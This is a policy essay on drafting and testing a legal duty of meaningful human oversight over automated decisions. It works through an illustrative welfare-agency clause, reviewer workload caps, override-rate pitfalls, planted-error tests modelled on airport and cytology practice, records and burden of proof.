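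Other governments have called for control without yet creating such a power. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most capable models and a possible international oversight body. In the United Kingdom, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps. Among them, the country lacks legal powers to examine models, controls on training and internal use, a power to stop, and safeguards for irreversible releases. Twelve days later, Andy Burnham told MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The committee's list is more useful to a drafter because it identifies powers that Parliament could grant.

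In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers say that traditional safeguards no longer suffice and that safety and security should be "absolute prerequisites" for developing and using AI. They would let lower-risk uses proceed faster. They also want the EU to enforce its existing laws and companies to report incidents and learn from near misses.

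The statement is non-binding advice. DG Humana also asks whether the statement is meant to protect the agency of the operator, the overseer or the person affected. For decisions about training and release, the advisers' most useful recommendation is that Europe should build the expertise and equipment to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. A regulator that could block a model but had to rely on the developer's own test results would be in much the same position as a benefits official who has ninety seconds to review a fraud score and no access to the records.

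## How could the duty be written and tested?

A legislature can put all seven parts of an enforceable duty into one clause. Suppose it is drafting for a welfare agency that pays housing benefit, and that the agency's software flags 400 claims a day as possible fraud. The clause built up here is an illustration, not the law of any country. It starts from a sentence much like UNESCO's:

> Humans shall retain final determination.

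The agency, its officials and the software company can all endorse this sentence because it doesn't assign a duty to any one of them. The drafter therefore begins by specifying who is bound and when.

> The agency shall ensure that a human official makes the final determination before it stops, reduces or delays a payment on a claim that software has flagged, or does anything of equivalent effect. The agency shall keep paying until the official has made that determination.

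Because the duty names the agency, the agency can no longer shift responsibility to the software company or to the official who signed. The agency is the right body to bind because it sets the caseload and decides which records officials can open. The list of triggers includes the loss of housing benefit, so the claimant no longer has to prove that the loss is "difficult to reverse". The list also covers cases where the agency marks a claim "incomplete" and waits for the claimant to give up.

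Both sides could still disagree about whether clicking "approve" is a determination, so the drafter replaces that word with actions.

> The official shall read the records behind the flag, give the claimant a chance to explain, consider any explanation, and then decide whether to stop the payment.

The agency might reply that its officials do all this, even if they take only ninety seconds and have no access to payroll data. The next addition therefore specifies how well they must do it.

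> The official shall have access to those records, training in the software's known errors, and power to continue the payment without anyone's approval. The agency shall allow an average of eight minutes a claim, and no official shall decide more than 52 flagged claims a day. Officials shall catch at least the share of wrong flags that the regulator sets.

Uber lost most of its case in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had done. A rule requiring companies to prove what their reviewers did would make that result predictable, so claimants would not depend on getting a sympathetic judge.

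> The agency shall record who made the decision, what they read beforehand, and their reasons, whether or not they agreed with the software. If the agency cannot show that an official decided as this clause requires, the decision shall count as one that no human made.

The last two parts settle who can act on a breach and what the claimant gets.

> The regulator may inspect the records, test officials with claims whose correct answers it knows, and suspend use of the software. A claimant may take a breach to court. The agency shall then pay the arrears, keep paying until a different official has decided the claim, and compensate the claimant for losses the breach caused.

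A real fraudster could also use this remedy, and would receive a few more weeks of benefit. The agency could reclaim that money after a proper decision, but it cannot give an honest family back the flat they lost. Lawyers would still argue about "equivalent effect", but a judge could compare the disputed step with the ones the clause names, as with the EU's rule for platform workers.

### Sixty-three seconds a claim

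If the agency assigns all 400 flags to one official who works seven hours, or 420 minutes, each claim gets about 63 seconds. At eight minutes a claim, the work takes 3,200 minutes and requires about eight officials, or nine once the agency allows for holidays and illness.

The eight minutes are an average. Officials might clear 100 obviously wrong flags in two minutes each and need ten minutes for each of the other 300. The agency would have to set the average by timing careful officials on real files, because an arbitrary number would not protect anyone.

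An agency with only four officials can review 208 claims a day. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that oversight rules presuppose that reviewers can scrutinise any amount of output, and proposes limiting the inflow to what they can handle. To do this, the agency would have to raise the score at which the software flags a claim. Otherwise, the backlog grows by 192 claims a day. Under the clause, the agency keeps paying those claimants while they wait, so it bears the cost of the backlog and has a reason to hire more officials. If payments stopped during the wait, the claimants would bear that cost.

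American law has limited the workload of human reviewers for decades. Federal rules in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, bar anyone in a laboratory from examining more than 100 cytology slides, such as Pap smears, in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. The Wadsworth Center (2026) draft of New York's laboratory standards sets a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides. European airports limit continuous viewing time instead of volume. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, quotes an EU rule under which cabin baggage screeners normally stop after 20 minutes of continuous viewing and spend at least ten minutes away from the images.

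Laboratories have also had to decide how to count a person's work when software selects which areas of a slide she should look at. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, US regulators and the pathologists' professional college agreed that such a review counts as half a slide if she sees nothing abnormal. If she sees something abnormal, she must examine the whole slide, and the two steps together count as one and a half slides. The welfare agency could similarly credit officials with a little time for continuing a payment and a lot for stopping one.

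### Exact rules and open standards

The clause could have required "enough time" instead of "eight minutes". Lawyers call the exact version a rule and the open version a standard. An official can satisfy the eight-minute rule by leaving a file open while she answers email. Under the standard, however, an agency does not know how many people to hire, and a claimant does not know whether she has a case until a judge rules.

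Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe the same choice for inspectors. They can use a checklist drawn from Article 14 of the AI Act, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an agency could pass while its officials approve every flag. Inspectors can instead use an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and researchers count the bad outputs the overseers detect and correctly override. That measures what the law is supposed to achieve, but it needs people trained in such studies, and the results may not hold in another office or after a software update.

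Checklists can also become very long. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to turn seven articles and one annex of the AI Act into practical questions for the developer of one kind of hiring tool. They produced 94 checklist items and 488 questions. At 15 minutes a question, a developer would need 122 hours to answer them all once.

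Leaving the standard open does not help companies either. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and that an organisation can always argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible. Cautious companies, meanwhile, hold back from using AI. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), cites a survey in which 34 per cent of larger firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, also reports that 84 per cent of organisations using AI say they check its outputs but only 67 per cent say they check them significantly, and it is not known what most of them mean by "check".

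The laboratory rules combine the two forms, an exact number and a standard based on results, better than anything in AI law. The limit of 100 slides is an absolute maximum that prevents the worst abuse, and the eCFR adds that laboratories must not use it as a performance target. Within that maximum, a supervisor sets a personal limit for each screener based on how accurate her work has been, and reassesses it at least every six months. The illustrative clause copies this structure, with a cap on claims and a minimum for wrong flags caught.

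The numbers should probably be set in regulations that the regulator can revise, not in the statute. But whoever writes them is deciding how many families may wrongly lose their benefit, and should have to do so in public. The EU has left much of this work to private standards bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that on 27 November the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the question of how open those bodies are.

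### Why an override rate proves little

Inspectors like override rates because software can count them. Suppose a program produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000. Each overrides 30, a rate of 3%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 30 | 2 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 0 | 28 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 48 |
| Errors after review | 20 | 76 |

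Both reviewers override 3 per cent of outputs. Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, but Reviewer B leaves more errors than there would have been without review. Overriding 30 outputs at random would leave 77 errors on average, so B's choices are little better than chance.

A minimum override rate would make this worse, since a reviewer can meet it by reversing every thirty-third output. A very low override rate does not prove that review is nominal, because the software may be good. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO in 2019 wanted organisations to look out for reviewers who both routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise recommends reading individual cases alongside the correction rate.

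Checking a sample of agreements is more informative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it as a way to find rubber-stamping, and American laboratories already have to do it. Before they report results, a senior colleague must re-examine at least 10 per cent of the gynecologic cases that screeners judged negative, chosen at random but including patients at higher risk. In the welfare agency, a second official could redecide one in ten of the stopped claims without seeing the first official's decision. However, the second official may share the first's blind spots, and nobody can assess either decision without knowing the right answer.

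### The planted-error test

In a planted-error test, the regulator knows the right answer beforehand. It prepares claims from invented people, each with a wrong flag and a file containing evidence that the flag is wrong. For example, the payroll record might show €2,900 where three payslips show €2,090. These claims go into the officials' ordinary queue. If an official stops the payment, it counts as a miss, and no real family loses anything.

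Suppose the regulator plants 60 errors over a month and the officials catch 42, or 70 per cent. With so few cases, chance can noticeably affect the result, so the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with that result) is wide, from roughly 57 to 80 per cent.

Airports have tested their staff this way for years. Software called threat image projection inserts stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain under EU rules and pass a test before returning to work. The average hit rate at the airport studied was 88 per cent. The planted images also help screeners notice threats, because people overlook things they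 rarely see. Real bombs are too rare to show screeners how well they are doing, so the planted images give them feedback that benefits officials lack.

A regulator could set the minimum share of wrong flags that officials must catch by looking at the harm done when they miss some. If 40 of the agency's 400 daily flags are wrong, officials who catch 70 per cent of them still stop 12 honest claims a day, and officials who catch 90 per cent stop four. The regulator cannot fairly demand more than careful people can achieve, so it should first give the same files to experienced officials with as much time as they want. If they catch 92 per cent of the wrong flags, a minimum of 80 per cent seems defensible. If they catch 60 per cent, the files do not contain enough information and the software should not be in use.

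The law also has to specify who bears the burden of proof when a test result is uncertain. If the minimum is 60 per cent, a score of 42 out of 60, or 70 per cent, does not establish whether the agency complies, because the confidence interval includes 60 per cent. The agency fails if it has to prove compliance, but passes if the regulator has to prove a breach. Testing more cases reduces the uncertainty. Catching 168 out of 240 is also 70 per cent, but the interval narrows to about 64 to 75 per cent, so the agency passes whoever has the burden of proof.

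Small tests are riskier still when a person's job depends on them. Under the eCFR, everyone who examines Pap smears must score at least 90 per cent on a yearly test of ten slides with known diagnoses. If every slide counted equally, a screener who is right 85 per cent of the time would pass slightly more than half the time, and one who is right 95 per cent of the time would fail about one test in eleven. To allow for such errors, the rules set out consequences in stages. After a first failure, the screener takes another test within 45 days. After a second, she gets training and colleagues recheck her slides. After a third, she must stop examining slides until she has completed 35 hours of education and passed a retest. A laboratory that ignores these steps can lose its certificate for this work and its payments from public health insurance.

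### How people game the test

Officials can pass the test by recognising the planted claims. When 51 screeners rated 600 planted X-ray images, they judged 34 per cent to have visible flaws or to show something no attacker would do, such as laying a gun on top of a small purse. The rate was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent for threats inside bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the method still works but needs better images. Invented benefit claims would have their own flaws, such as a claimant with no history or an employer nobody can find. Somebody would also need to answer the phone when officials call to check a claim, because otherwise the most diligent officials would be the first to notice that it was invented.

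An official can also catch every planted error by reversing every flag. The regulator should therefore mix in flags it knows are correct and count how many of these the official overturns. Reviewer B would do badly on both measures.

The agency has more ways to cheat on the test than its staff do. It could write easy test cases, so the regulator should supply the cases, as the UK's Department for Transport does for airports with an approved library of threat images. If the agency suspected that a claim was a test, it could give it to its best official or have three people discuss it. Laboratories face the same temptation, and the *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, forbid them to send test samples elsewhere or to test them more often than patients' samples. The agency could also keep difficult claims out of the officials' queue. *Beyond accuracy*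 (2026), on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. To test for this, the regulator would have to enter its claims before the software sorts them.

British organisations can already run a similar test. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option, though the regulator does not expect organisations to do it.

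### Records that can support a finding

A catch rate of 90 per cent does not show whether anyone considered one particular woman's explanation, so she needs a record of her own case.

According to Janssen, a court or regulator can use such a record to answer a yes-or-no question only if the record labels events in legally relevant terms and shows the relation between them on which the answer depends. Suppose the agency's log reads "document 7 opened 10.04, stop confirmed 10.12". Nobody can tell from this, or from any number of similar unlabelled entries, whether the official considered the claimant's explanation. The log would have to identify document 7 as that explanation, and show that the person who opened it was the one who decided and had the power to decide otherwise.

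Janssen emphasises that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a clearly labelled record can still be false or incomplete. The method also does not cover fairness or discrimination, which are patterns across many decisions. A regulator therefore needs tests for these patterns as well as records of individual decisions.

Written reasons fill part of the gap if the agency requires them whether an official agrees or disagrees with the system. The ICO wants organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. But an official who must write a paragraph to disagree and only click to agree will agree more often late in the working day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reasons for both decisions, and the clause includes that requirement.

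### Assessment, audit and the burden of proof

Before the agency switches the software on, it should have to record how many flags it expects, how many officials will review them, and what catch rate they achieved in a trial. The ICO asks for a test plan with the sample size, the target accuracy and the tolerated error. *Beyond accuracy* adds that the records should name the people who must defend the assessment and those entitled to examine it, and set out which results require a response. Recording this early prevents the after-the-fact excuses that Langer and colleagues worry about. For example, an agency that promised to suspend the software if the catch rate fell below 70 per cent cannot easily justify accepting 55 per cent later.

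An outside body should grade the agency's test. American laboratories, for example, must enrol in government-approved testing programmes run by two professional societies. Experiments everywhere would cost too much, so Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test where the answers are unclear. A dishonest agency can avoid that test by giving clear but false answers, so a regulator should also test some agencies at random.

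Complaints are a poor substitute for an audit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may stay silent because they do not know how to object or fear the consequences. An auditor should check how long objections take to resolve, how many succeed, and whether the same mistake recurs.

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but outsiders can see only procedures, such as a training certificate. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. Automation bias, which no certificate would have revealed, accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

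The duty could be written as a contract in which the supplier promises a large payment if human oversight fails, since a supplier with poor oversight could not afford to make that promise. According to Bauer, the payment is limited by how much money the supplier has and by courts' reluctance to enforce sums far above the actual loss. The benefits claimant would also not be a party to the contract.

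The clause requires the agency, rather than the claimant, to prove that a person decided, because the agency has the log, the staff and the software, while the claimant has only a letter. The objection is that an agency could have a sound decision overturned because a server failed. The clause therefore allows other evidence, such as testimony from the official, and the main consequence of failing to prove the point is a new decision. That is a mild penalty for bad record-keeping, but it would be too mild for an agency that deleted its logs on purpose, so the regulator should be able to fine an agency that does this.

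### What small organisations would pay

If an official costs €40,000 a year, eight cost €320,000. Over 250 working days the agency reviews 100,000 flags, so each review costs €3.20. If one flag in ten is wrong and the officials catch 70 per cent of those errors, they prevent 7,000 wrongful stops a year at about €46 each.

Smaller organisations need less time for review. If a town's software flags ten claims a day, an official needs 80 minutes to review them. But preparing an impact assessment or a set of convincing fake claims takes about as much work for ten flags as for 400. Vague rules are also harder on small organisations, which have no compliance department to interpret them. The law should let small deployers share the fixed work, or have the regulator do it, but still require them to review claims, because eviction harms a family just as much in a small town.

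Testing is harder to scale down. If the regulator plants one error for every 20 real flags, the large agency will receive 60 planted errors in three days, while the town will take about six months. Twelve such towns using the same software could reach 60 together in ten working days, but each would contribute only five cases, and the average could look good even if nobody in one town reads the files. For the smallest offices, an inspector would probably learn more by reading 30 recent decisions and telephoning some of the claimants.
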